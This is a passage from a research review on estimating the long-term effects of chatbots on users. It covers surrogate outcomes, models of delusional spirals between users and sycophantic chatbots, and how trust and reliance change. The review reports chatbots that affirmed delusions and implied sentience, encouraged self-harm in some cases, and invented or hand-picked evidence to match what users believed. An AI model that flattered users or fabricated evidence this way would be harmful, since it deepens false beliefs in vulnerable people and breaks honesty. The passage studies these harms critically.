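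Much of this apparent precision comes from the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the same 18 months of data were compatible with any effect from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. Early employment is also closely related to later employment, while four weeks of loneliness scores may be much worse at predicting loneliness over the next three years.

### How a projection can go wrong

Suppose the sycophantic chatbot also makes people less willing to apologise after a quarrel, so they lose friends over the years. Surveys of loneliness and reliance after four weeks would not detect this. If losing friends adds 0.15 to later loneliness, the true effect is 0.26 instead of the projected 0.11. If the chatbot instead persuades some people to join a club, which lowers later loneliness by 0.15, the true effect is −0.04 and the projection has the wrong sign.

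A treatment can improve a surrogate but worsen the outcome, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug for irregular heart rhythms. People with these rhythms were more likely to die of heart problems, and the drug reduced the rhythms, so regulators approved it. Later trials found that the drug increased the risk of such deaths.

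*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging this danger. Applied to a chatbot that makes people less lonely in its first month, they are:

- Could the chatbot do harm by a path that bypasses early loneliness? It might comfort people in the evening and leave them less time for friends.
- Could something else explain why early and later loneliness go together? A divorce may cause both, in which case relieving the early loneliness does less good than the coefficient suggests.
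- Could the chatbot reduce early loneliness mainly in people whose early loneliness doesn't matter later?

To illustrate the last possibility, suppose half of a chatbot's users are having a lonely month that will have no effect on them in three years. In the other half, 80% of any early change in loneliness lasts. The chatbot lowers early loneliness by 0.30 in the first half and raises it by 0.10 in the second, so average early loneliness falls by 0.10. Multiplying that by the average coefficient of 0.4 gives a projected later fall of 0.04. But later loneliness actually stays the same in the first half and rises by 0.08 in the second, an average rise of 0.04.

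A four-week trial measures only four weeks of use, but many users continue for longer. Suppose every four weeks of use adds 0.10 to loneliness, and half of the existing effect fades in the same time. With continued use, the effect grows from 0.10 to 0.15, then 0.175, and approaches 0.20. For someone who stops after four weeks, it shrinks to 0.05 and then 0.025. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) adapts the surrogate index to continued treatment by dividing time into intervals. The method predicts each interval's measurements from those of the previous interval, and the final outcome from those of the last interval. Its accuracy depends on the assumption that these relationships stay the same after the trial.

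### Why early satisfaction is a poor surrogate

Companies can easily find out whether users liked a reply, but this is a poor guide to whether a chatbot is good for them. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the appeal of emotional topics faded, as did the appeal of warm chatbots. People rated emotional conversations 2.6 points more engaging than policy debates in the first session, on a 100-point scale. Over the whole month, there was no significant difference in engagement, and people found the emotional conversations 4.3 points less helpful. The group that had emotional conversations also ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than the policy group.

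Reliance might have been a better warning sign. People who discussed emotional topics relied on the chatbot more, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. This trial could not show whether reliance after a month predicts anything about a user's life years later.

Satisfaction also becomes less informative when companies optimise for it. Athey and colleagues describe a similar problem with advertising. If people who click on informative advertisements often buy the product, clicks predict sales. A misleading advertisement attracts clicks from people who have no interest in buying, and the prediction fails. Also recording how long people stay on the website would reduce the error. Flattery may raise a chatbot's ratings in the same way, so researchers would also need early measurements such as whether users later regretted following its advice.

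Even a suitable measure can miss an effect if it is taken too early. When Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI for two weeks, feelings of competence and autonomy did not differ significantly between the groups at the end. Two weeks later, both were 0.18 standard deviations higher among those who had abstained for the full two weeks. This later finding is less certain because response to the last survey was uneven.

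### What online platforms have learned

Online platforms have used surrogates for years, because they run thousands of short experiments and care about results months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. A typical task was to use a week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect the number of daily users after six months.

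The experts thought that effects rarely change sign over time. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. But the experts made an exception for changes to the quality of content. Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.

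Flattery, like clickbait, has immediate appeal, so chatbots could be another exception. The platforms' good record also concerns business outcomes such as visits and revenue, and a chatbot that made people dependent would do well on those. And because companies usually stop experiments that have bad early results, they have little long-term data on harmful changes.

The experts preferred to learn the relation between early and later effects from long experiments instead of ordinary user data, because people with plenty of free time are active both now and later, whatever the platform does. Pandora, a music service, compared several methods based on ordinary user data with a 21-month experiment on advertising, and some of the methods got even the sign of the effect wrong.

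Estimating the two coefficients in the loneliness example from experiments alone would take at least two long trials. If one trial raised early loneliness by 0.10 without changing reliance, and later loneliness rose by 0.05, the first coefficient would be 0.5. If another raised reliance by 0.20 without changing early loneliness, and later loneliness rose by 0.06, the second would be 0.3. In real trials, a treatment group that happens to include more lonely people will look lonelier both early and late, which can make the early and later effects seem related when they aren't. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting each trial's participants in two and estimating the early effect from one half and the later effect from the other.

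None of these studies applies the method to chatbots. Sigerson and colleagues say only that chatbots may present a similar problem, with a change to the model or its instructions in place of a new ranking algorithm. They also conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment, and that even a few such experiments are valuable for checking a surrogate.

### Joining users with different histories

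Researchers can also cover several years of use in less time by recruiting people who started at different times. For example, they could follow three groups for 1.5 years: new users, people who have used a chatbot for one year, and people who have used one for two. The groups would cover 0 to 1.5 years, 1 to 2.5 years and 2 to 3.5 years of use. If the groups' results agree where these periods overlap, researchers can join them into one curve covering 3.5 years. Psychologists call this an *accelerated longitudinal design*.

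The main danger is that long-term users are the ones who didn't quit. In the year-long study of Character.AI users, a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using chatbots. If a quarter left every year, 42% of the original users would remain after three years. If the least lonely users left first, average loneliness would rise with length of use even if the chatbot affected nobody. Researchers can remove part of this error by following each person and joining the changes within people instead of the groups' averages. They still have to assume that those who left would have changed in the same way as those who stayed.

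Early adopters may also differ from later adopters in other ways. The same problem makes it hard to interpret the link between account age and the benefit of giving up AI.

### When the model changes during the study

People who started in different years also started with different models. The same problem arises within a long study when a company updates its chatbot. Sigerson and colleagues write a person's outcome at time *t* as

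*Y*ₜ(*Z*₁, *Z*₂, …, *Z*ₜ)

where each *Z* is the version the person had at that time. The outcome depends on the whole sequence. Someone who used a flattering version for three months and then a neutral one may end up different from someone who used them in the opposite order.

Researchers can keep the model fixed, as Kirk and colleagues did by running an open model themselves. But that model was far smaller than the leading systems, and the longer a study lasts, the less a fixed model resembles what people use. Researchers could instead let the product change and estimate the effect of having access to it, updates included. This could show whether a product harmed its users, but not which version was responsible. A company could find out more by delaying each update for a random group of users, though only for as long as it was willing to keep the old version running.

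Results may stay applicable for longer if researchers study a behaviour instead of a particular model. Within days, they can measure how warm or sycophantic a new model is and compare it with the levels tested in earlier trials. This assumes that the same level of a behaviour has the same effect in a more capable model, which may be wrong if that model is also more persuasive.

### Extending a trend

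The simplest method is to fit a curve to a trial's results and extend it, but curves that fit equally well can give very different predictions. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the engagement gap shrank from 11 points to about 4 in 20 sessions. A straight line through these results puts the gap at −25 by the hundredth session, which would mean that people found cold chatbots far more engaging. If the gap shrinks by 5% of its current size each session, it ends up close to zero. It could also level off at about 4. Halfway through the trial, the straight line and the 5% curve differ by less than one point.

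Platforms have seen effects level off in some cases. Google found that the effects of showing more or fewer advertisements rose steeply at first and then stabilised, roughly following an exponential curve:

effect after *t* days = *L* × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*))

Here *L* is the long-term effect and *h* is the number of days until half of it has appeared. Experts at the workshop estimated *h* at about a month for the effect of ranking changes on daily users of social media. If such a change follows this curve, a one-week test measures 15% of the long-term effect and a four-week test 48%. At Pandora, some effects of advertising were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

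Loneliness may not follow this curve, and a four-week trial cannot estimate *h* for friendships that fade over years. To choose between curves, researchers need some much longer trials or a model of how each period of use changes the next.

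## Mathematical models of a user and a chatbot influencing each other

Models of how one exchange with a chatbot affects the next have so far mostly concerned *delusional spirals*, long series of conversations in which a user becomes more and more certain of an outlandish belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, an organisation for people emotionally harmed by chatbots, has documented almost 300 cases of this kind.

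In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) proposed a feedback loop between user and chatbot. The user voices a suspicion, the chatbot affirms it, the user returns with a stronger version, and the chatbot affirms that too. The name comes from a rare psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion. Dohnány and colleagues also reproduced the loop between two language models, one playing a paranoid user.

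Three papers from 2026 model this feedback loop with equations. Two of them use *log-odds*. If *p* is a probability, its log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes about 1 and 27% becomes about −1. On this scale, separate influences can be added together.

### Chat logs from 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) collected the data for one of these models. It obtained chat logs from 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. Many came through the Human Line Project, and some had already appeared in news reports. One of the 19 died by suicide. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

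A language model labeled each message with whichever of 28 codes applied, using the three previous messages as context. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots implied they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have talked longer and become more affectionate.

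The labels contain many errors. Two researchers read every message that the language model had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal ones and 82 of the 133 violent ones. After the confirmed suicidal messages, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no signs of delusion, and they had no comparison group. Their percentages therefore describe only these 19 people and cannot show how common spirals are. They also warn that several codes, such as praise for the user's ideas, also apply to many harmless conversations.

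### A model with four paths of influence

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, fitted a model to 390,447 messages from the same 19 people. The input is the order of the messages and a label for each one, which records whether it endorses a delusion. The output is the probability that the next message will endorse one. A delusional message can raise this probability along four paths:

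| Path | Name in the paper | Average influence in the logs (log-odds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User → chatbot | Belief mirroring | 0.25 |
| Chatbot → user | Belief reinforcement | 0.38 |
| User → same user | Belief entrenchment | 0.39 |
| Chatbot → same chatbot | Self-consistency maintenance | 1.08 |

For each speaker, the model adds up two of these influences:

log-odds of a delusional message = *α* + *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂

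Here *α* is the speaker's baseline, *z*₁ is the accumulated influence of the other speaker, and *z*₂ is that of the speaker's own earlier messages. The *β*s translate these amounts into log-odds. Each *z* changes from one of the speaker's turns to the next:

*z*ₜ = e^(−*λ*) × (*z*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ)

The term *u*ₜ is the number of new delusional messages on that path, usually 0 or 1. Multiplying by e^(−*λ*) makes old influence fade by the same proportion at every turn, which is called *exponential decay*. If new delusional messages arrive before the influence of earlier ones has faded, their effects add up.

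For the influence of a user's message on the chatbot, the revised version of the paper estimates a *β* of 5.68 and a *λ* of 1.51. In the other direction, *β* is 1.25 and *λ* is 0.86. The influence of a single delusional message then develops as follows:

| | User's message on the chatbot | Chatbot's message on the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any decay | 5.68 | 1.25 |
| First reply | 1.25 | 0.53 |
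| Second reply | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Third reply | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The two curves cross when 5.68e^(−1.51*n*) = 1.25e^(−0.86*n*), which gives

*n* = ln(5.68/1.25) / (1.51 − 0.86) ≈ 2.3 turns

Mehta and colleagues correctly conclude that users have a strong but brief influence on chatbots, while chatbots have a weaker and longer-lasting influence on users. But both influences are small by the time the chatbot's becomes the larger one. At the third reply, an earlier delusional message from the chatbot raises the odds of one from the user by only about 10%. Added up over all later replies, a delusional message from the user still has more influence (1.6) than one from the chatbot (0.9). The chatbots' influence on users also came from sending more delusional messages than users did (59,822 versus 27,677).

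The strength of the users' influence is the least certain of these estimates. An earlier version of the paper, which used a cruder approximation, estimated it at 2.57, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.16 to 8.31. The averages in the table of paths and the estimates for self-influence also come from that version.

By those estimates, the strongest influence was that of a chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. A chatbot had about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion when neither side had recently sent a delusional message. That rose to 17% in the turn after the chatbot sent one delusional message, and to 81% after a long unbroken run of them, even without further encouragement from the user. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to training, in which language models learn to produce text that is likely to follow the text so far. A sudden contradiction is unlikely to follow. They recommend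 testing whether a chatbot can correct itself after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one to begin with.

### Does the chatbot's side matter?

Mehta and colleagues tested whether chatbots merely echoed their users by fitting a second model that left out the chatbot's influence on the user. If users drove their own delusions, removing that influence should have made little difference to the predictions. The complete model fitted better, with a test statistic of about 3,000, where 8 would have been statistically significant.

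With so many messages, even a small improvement is highly statistically significant. In the earlier version, the complete model raised the log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the data, by 1,504 across 180,921 user messages. On average, it gave the user's actual behavior a probability only about 0.8% higher. Many messages are easy to predict with or without the path, so it may matter more at particular moments, but the test statistic alone exaggerates its importance.

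*Granger causality* means that one series of events helps to predict another beyond what the second series' own past can predict. Despite the name, it does not prove cause, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, and there are several other possible explanations for their data. For example, a conversation may turn to faster-than-light travel, and both sides then write implausible things about it for a while.

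Errors in the labels can also create the appearance of influence. According to most human raters, about a third of the user messages labelled as delusional were not, and the labelling model missed a fifth of those that were. A user's previous label is therefore an imperfect sign of what the user believed. If the chatbot mirrors the user, its reply is a second sign that helps predict the user's next message, even if the reply has no effect on the user. The cross-lagged panel model produces false effects between loneliness and chatbot use for the same reason. The labelling model was also given the three preceding messages, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made it more likely to label the user's next message as delusional.

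The model resets every *z* to zero at the start of each conversation, so it covers influence only within a conversation and cannot show how a belief grows over weeks. All 19 people had delusions, so the model also cannot show why most users never develop any.

A fair test of the two-way model would use new people, including some without delusions, and have humans label each side's messages without seeing the other's. If the chatbot's messages then no longer improved predictions of the user's next message, the model would lose its main support. A stricter test would randomly vary the chatbot's replies.

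### A perfectly logical user

Chandra and colleagues fitted nothing to data. They asked whether a sycophantic chatbot could mislead someone who never makes a mistake in reasoning. Their simulated user is unsure whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are, and starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If the user thinks there is a 60% chance that vaccines are dangerous, that is the stated opinion in 60% of rounds.
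2. The chatbot privately finds two facts, such as news stories. Each independently supports the truth with a probability of 60% and the falsehood with a probability of 40%.
3. The chatbot reports one. With probability *π* it is sycophantic and picks whatever best supports the stated opinion, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two at random.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

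In terms of odds, the rule is

new odds of the falsehood = old odds × P(answer if false) / P(answer if true)

A *naive* user assumes that the chatbot always picks a fact at random. Each misleading answer then multiplies the odds of the falsehood by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. To become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, the user needs 12 more misleading answers than reassuring ones, since 1.5¹² is about 130. Chandra and colleagues count a simulation as a *catastrophic* spiral if the user becomes that sure within 100 rounds.

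With an impartial chatbot it happens in fewer than 1% of cases. Suppose instead that half of the answers are sycophantic. While the user is undecided, 45% of answers are misleading, so the user will probably still learn the truth. But if the first two answers are misleading, the user's belief in the falsehood rises to 69%. The user then states the falsehood more often, and 55% of the answers become misleading, which tends to strengthen the belief further. If every answer is sycophantic, the user is equally likely to end up certain of the truth or of the falsehood.

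Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each of eleven values of *π*. Even at *π* = 0.1, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. They also tested a chatbot that made random claims regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every value of *π* above zero. The effect therefore depends partly on the user's opinion influencing the chatbot's next answer, and not only on false information.

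### Why facts and warnings are not enough

A sycophantic chatbot that is prevented from inventing anything (a "factual sycophant") can still choose which of its two facts to report. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it can support this if at least one fact does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6², or 64%. If the user says that they are safe, it reports a misleading fact only when both are misleading, which has a probability of 0.4², or 16%.

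| Chatbot | Misleading answers when the user states the falsehood | Misleading answers when the user states the truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Sycophantic, can invent | 100% | 0% |
| Sycophantic, facts only | 64% | 16% |

With an undecided user, the factual sycophant gives misleading answers 40% of the time, the same rate as the impartial chatbot. It becomes more dangerous only once the user leans towards the falsehood. Every fact it reports is true, but the naive user treats a hand-picked fact as if it were chosen at random. In the simulations, restricting the sycophant to facts made spirals less common, but they still became more frequent as *π* increased.

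Another remedy is to warn the user. Chandra and colleagues modelled an *informed* user, who knows how a sycophantic chatbot selects its answers but not how often this particular chatbot does so (*π*). The user starts by treating every value of *π* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and learns about both *π* and vaccines from the chatbot's answers. Spirals became much rarer, but for *π* between 0.1 and 0.5 they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5 the risk fell, because the chatbot agreed so constantly that the user could tell it was sycophantic.

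The informed user is still vulnerable because an answer that agrees with them may be either flattery or real information. Ignoring every such answer would teach them very little, so they have to give these answers some weight, and a long unlucky run can still mislead them. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics in which a prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing what to investigate, even if the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor chooses. The two remedies also work poorly together, since a chatbot limited to facts misled informed users more often than one that could make things up, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than fabrication.

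The paper's title makes this risk sound larger than it is. The naive user reasons correctly but starts from a false assumption about the chatbot. An informed user doesn't make that assumption, and a general property of Bayesian updating then limits how often such users are misled. Averaged over all the levels of sycophancy that the user considers possible, at most about 1% of them ever become 99% sure of the falsehood. Chandra and colleagues note that even very small increases matter when a billion people use chatbots, which is true if real people resemble the informed user.

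### A test with real people

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested a related model on 557 people. Participants tried to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was "all even numbers", but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another example from a chatbot. An example such as 8, 10, 12 fits both the narrow guess and the true rule, so it makes people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

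When the chatbot showed random even numbers, 29.5% of people found the rule and average confidence fell by 57 points. When GPT-5.1 ran the game without instructions on which examples to choose, only 5.9% found the rule and average confidence rose by 5 points. Telling the chatbot to confirm each guess produced similar results. Dropout was highest in the random-number group, but too low to explain a difference this large.

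This is good evidence that a chatbot's choice of examples can make people more confident in a wrong answer. The task took about five minutes and participants had no stake in the rule, so the result shows little about strongly held beliefs. The experiment also did not test the whole loop of user and chatbot influencing each other over dozens of rounds.

Chandra and colleagues' model makes the unusual prediction that, among people who know a chatbot may flatter them, moderate sycophancy misleads more of them than extreme sycophancy. Researchers could test the model better by randomly assigning levels of sycophancy in a longer version of the number game. If the most sycophantic chatbot misled the most people, the model's account of informed users would be wrong. The model also leaves out the largest influence that Mehta and colleagues found, because its chatbot has no memory and does not keep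 its answers consistent with earlier ones.

### A model with a tipping point

In the simulations, belief grew by itself once it passed a certain level. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) examines when this happens. Its state variable *H* is the log-odds of a delusional view against an objective one, so *H* is positive when the user leans towards the delusion. The model uses the user's own tendencies and the strength of the feedback to calculate the level at which belief settles.

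Without a chatbot, the user drifts towards the delusional view at rate *r*₁ and back at rate *r*₂. If *p* is the probability of the delusional view, then

d*p*/d*t* = *r*₁(1 − *p*) − *r*₂*p*

To change from *p* to *H*, divide by *p*(1 − *p*):

d*H*/d*t* = *r*₁/*p* − *r*₂/(1 − *p*) = *r*₁(1 + e^(−*H*)) − *r*₂(1 + e^*H*)

If both rates equal *r*, this simplifies to −*r*(e^*H* − e^(−*H*)), or −2*r* sinh *H*, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. This term pulls the user back towards indecision. Ghosh and colleagues then add the chatbot's influence as *aH*. The gain *a* is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user likes flattery, so it is zero if either is zero. The whole equation is

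d*H*/d*t* = *aH* − 2*r* sinh *H*

When *H* is small, sinh *H* is almost equal to *H*, so the right-hand side is about (*a* − 2*r*)*H*. If *a* is less than 2*r*, a slight leaning fades. It fades more slowly as *a* approaches 2*r*, and this slowing could serve as a warning sign. If *a* is greater than 2*r*, a slight leaning grows. Because sinh *H* eventually grows faster than *aH*, belief settles at a new level where the two terms are equal. The tipping point is *a* = 2*r*, where the single attractor in the middle is replaced by two, one on each side.

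With *r* = 0.5, the tipping point is at *a* = 1. For *a* = 1.5, the stable states are *H* = ±1.62, the nonzero solutions of 1.5*H* = sinh *H*. The user ends up about 83% confident in either the delusion or the objective view, depending on which way they first leaned.

| Gain *a* (with *r* = 0.5) | Stable values of *H* | Confidence in the view the user settles on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0 | 50% (undecided) |
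| 1.1 | ±0.76 | 68% |
| 1.5 | ±1.62 | 83% |
| 2.0 | ±2.18 | 90% |
| 10.8 | ±4.60 | 99% |

In this version of the model, confidence rises gradually beyond the threshold, although Ghosh and colleagues write of unshakeable convictions there. A user needs nearly 11 times the threshold gain to reach 99% confidence, the level that Chandra and colleagues call catastrophic.

Sudden jumps in the probability of the delusion appear when the two rates differ. A user with *r*₁ = 0.4 and *r*₂ = 0.6 leans towards reality and, without a chatbot, settles at a 40% probability of the delusion. As *a* rises, flattery strengthens the objective view, which is the only stable state below about *a* = 1.68. Above that, a delusional state exists too, and a crisis or a run of bad information could push the user into it. If *a* then fell slightly below 1.68, the delusional state would disappear, and the probability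 of the delusion would drop from about 72% to about 9%.

Outside evidence can also remove the delusional state. Ghosh and colleagues model this evidence by subtracting a term that includes random noise, because sources vary in quality. In the symmetric case, a steady push from the evidence eliminates the delusional state if it exceeds 0.33 when *a* = 1.5, or 0.90 when *a* = 2. If the chatbot selects evidence to suit the user, the push changes direction with *H* and adds to *a*. This agrees with Chandra and colleagues' finding that facts alone are not enough.

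### What would test the tipping point

Nobody has measured *a*, *r*₁ or *r*₂ in people. Ghosh and colleagues chose the values, so none of these thresholds applies to a real user or chatbot. The unit of time is also undefined, so a belief could take an hour or a year to settle.

The form of the equation is also an assumption. In the symmetric model, a user without a chatbot gradually becomes undecided about everything, including things they have known since childhood. To keep the mathematics manageable, Ghosh and colleagues assumed that the feedback term *aH* grows in proportion to belief. If a chatbot's effect on the user levelled off early, the tipping point could remain, but the second stable state would be weaker.

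The model still makes a testable prediction. Researchers could recruit people with no opinion on a harmless question and randomly assign them chatbots with different levels of sycophancy, set as precisely as Kirk and colleagues set warmth. At low levels, people's final confidence should cluster around one value. Above a threshold, it should split into two clusters, even among people who started out alike. The model would be wrong if confidence formed only one cluster at every level, or if it simply rose with sycophancy. Two clusters alone would not confirm the model, because Chandra and colleagues' naive users also split into two groups.

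Ghosh and colleagues propose a simpler check of the chatbot. A tester asks about the same question in several separate conversations, leaning slightly toward one side in some and toward the other in the rest. If the chatbot's evidence switches sides to match the tester's lean, the chatbot may be sycophantic. This test could show that a chatbot echoes people's views, but not that doing so moves their beliefs past a tipping point.

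### Cause, or only content?

All three models allow a chatbot to change what a user believes, but sceptics doubt that chatbots do much more than supply the subject of a delusion. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) argues that people with psychosis have long worked books, films, music and new technology into their delusions. An account from 1919 describes patients who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and later patients thought television presenters were speaking to them personally. According to *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (2026), some patients now believe their phones or social media platforms read their thoughts. The belief that a chatbot is sentient could be the latest example, occurring in someone who would have become ill anyway.

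Individual cases cannot refute this. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026) attributes the patient's psychosis to a substance. Torres was taking ketamine, which can itself produce symptoms of psychosis. The review *Characterizing the spiral* (2026) concludes that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users, about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania cannot refute it either, because any group of 800 million people includes many with these conditions.

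But a chatbot, unlike a television, answers the user. In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, changing the chatbot's answers changed what people believed, at least about a number puzzle. Mehta and colleagues' result also suggests, though weakly, that a chatbot's answers have an effect. Carlbring and Andersson also accept that sycophancy may reinforce psychotic thinking, so they mainly dispute that the danger is new.

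There is better evidence that chatbots can strengthen or prolong a delusion than that they can start one, since all three models and the number puzzle describe how a belief grows once someone has it. So far, little beyond case reports supports the claim that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. The sceptics also have a good argument that a chatbot disagreeing with its users might not have helped them much. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting patients' delusions has long been known not to cure them.

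The two sides make different predictions about whole populations. If chatbots supply only the content of delusions, delusions about sentient machines should become more common while the total number of new psychosis cases stays the same. Health records could show whether that total changes, though drug use and changes in diagnosis also affect it.

Researchers cannot ethically try to make people delusional, but they could test a remedy. A company could give a random half of its users a version of the chatbot that stops affirming implausible beliefs and steers the conversation back to ordinary life, and offer it to the other half a few weeks later. Researchers would then compare the users in each half who had already expressed such beliefs. If those with the new version expressed them just as often as those still waiting for it, and did no better in clinical interviews, sceptics would have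 strong evidence that the chatbot's agreement had not been sustaining the beliefs. If they recovered sooner, the agreement had helped sustain the delusions, whatever started them.

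## How trust, reliance and skill change with use

All chatbot users have to decide which answers to act on. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), drawing on research on automation, defines *trust* as an attitude towards a system whose performance is uncertain, and *reliance* as behaviour. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and reliance by observing whether people follow the system's advice. The two need not change together. For example, a doctor may distrust a program but follow its advice because she has no time to check it.

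*PaperTrail* (2026) compared an ordinary interface for a language model that answers questions about research papers with one that linked the model's claims to the evidence for them. The 26 participants used both, and their trust in the model was 0.44 standard deviations lower with the second interface, but they did not rely on the model significantly less. A study this small can easily miss a modest change in behaviour, so it is stronger evidence that trust fell than that reliance stayed the same.

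### Measuring appropriate reliance

Reliance is *appropriate* when people follow a system where it is right and not where it is wrong. To measure this, researchers need tasks with known answers. Suppose someone has used a chatbot for three months and now makes 200 decisions with its help. The numbers are invented:

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User follows it | 144 | 30 | 174 |
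| User does not follow it | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The user relies on the chatbot in 174 of 200 decisions, or 87%. Reliance is appropriate in 154 of the 200, or 77%, because the user follows right advice in 144 and rejects wrong advice in 10. The 30 decisions in which the user follows wrong advice are *over-reliance*, and the 16 in which the user rejects right advice are *under-reliance*.

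Now suppose that in the first week the same user followed 112 of 160 right answers and 16 of 40 wrong ones. Reliance was then appropriate in 112 + 24 = 136 decisions, or 68%. The score has since risen by nine points, yet the user now rejects only 25% of the chatbot's errors, down from 60%. The score rose because the user follows the chatbot more often and the chatbot is usually right. Someone who always followed it would score 80%. Researchers should therefore report separately how often people follow right answers (here up from 70% to 90%) and how often they follow wrong ones (up from 40% to 75%). The gap between these rates has halved, from 30 points to 15, which means the user has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

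A user who agrees with the chatbot may have reached the same answer alone. To separate agreement from reliance, researchers can ask for the user's own answer first, then show the chatbot's and let the user choose again. When the two answers differ, researchers can see whether the user switches if the chatbot is right and keeps their own answer if it is wrong.

### From a juice factory to the Beta distribution

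An early model of how trust changes came from an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*. They could set two pumps and a heater to automatic or manual control. A pump failed on trials 26 and 40. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

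Lee and Moray predicted trust from its previous level, the plant's output and any fault. In simplified form, their model is

trustₜ = *a* × trustₜ₋₁ + *b* × outputₜ − *c* × faultₜ + error

where *a* is the share of trust that carries over from one trial to the next. If *a* is 0.8 and a fault lowers trust by 2 points, trust is still 1.6 points lower on the next trial and about 1.3 points lower on the one after. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a series of four experiments with a simulated plant, found this kind of delay, with the effects of faults spread over several trials.

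Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, instead treat trust as a running tally of successes and failures. They describe it with a *Beta distribution*, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, *α* and *β*. The predicted level of trust is the distribution's mean:

trust = *α* / (*α* + *β*)

Each success adds a weight *s* to *α*, and each failure adds a weight *f* to *β*. The starting values represent what the person expects before using the system. Take someone who starts with 2 and 2, and for whom a success counts 1 and a failure 5:

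| | *α* | *β* | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before use | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After ten successes | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
| After one failure | 12 | 7 | 0.63 |
| After 30 more successes | 42 | 7 | 0.86 |

The person needs 30 successes to recover from a single failure. The same failure does less damage later because the tally is longer. After 100 successes, it would lower trust only from 0.98 to 0.94. In Lee and Moray's equation, by contrast, a fault has the same immediate effect whenever it happens.

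If the system is right with a constant probability *r*, trust eventually settles at

*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

For a system that is right 90% of the time, with the weights above, this is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. A person who weighed successes and failures equally would settle at 0.90.

### Do failures weigh more than successes?

Yang and colleagues tested this by giving 75 people a memory task. Participants looked at 150 pictures and then, in each of 40 trials, picked which of two pictures they had seen before. An automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time then recommended an answer, and participants chose again. They learned whether their final answer was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

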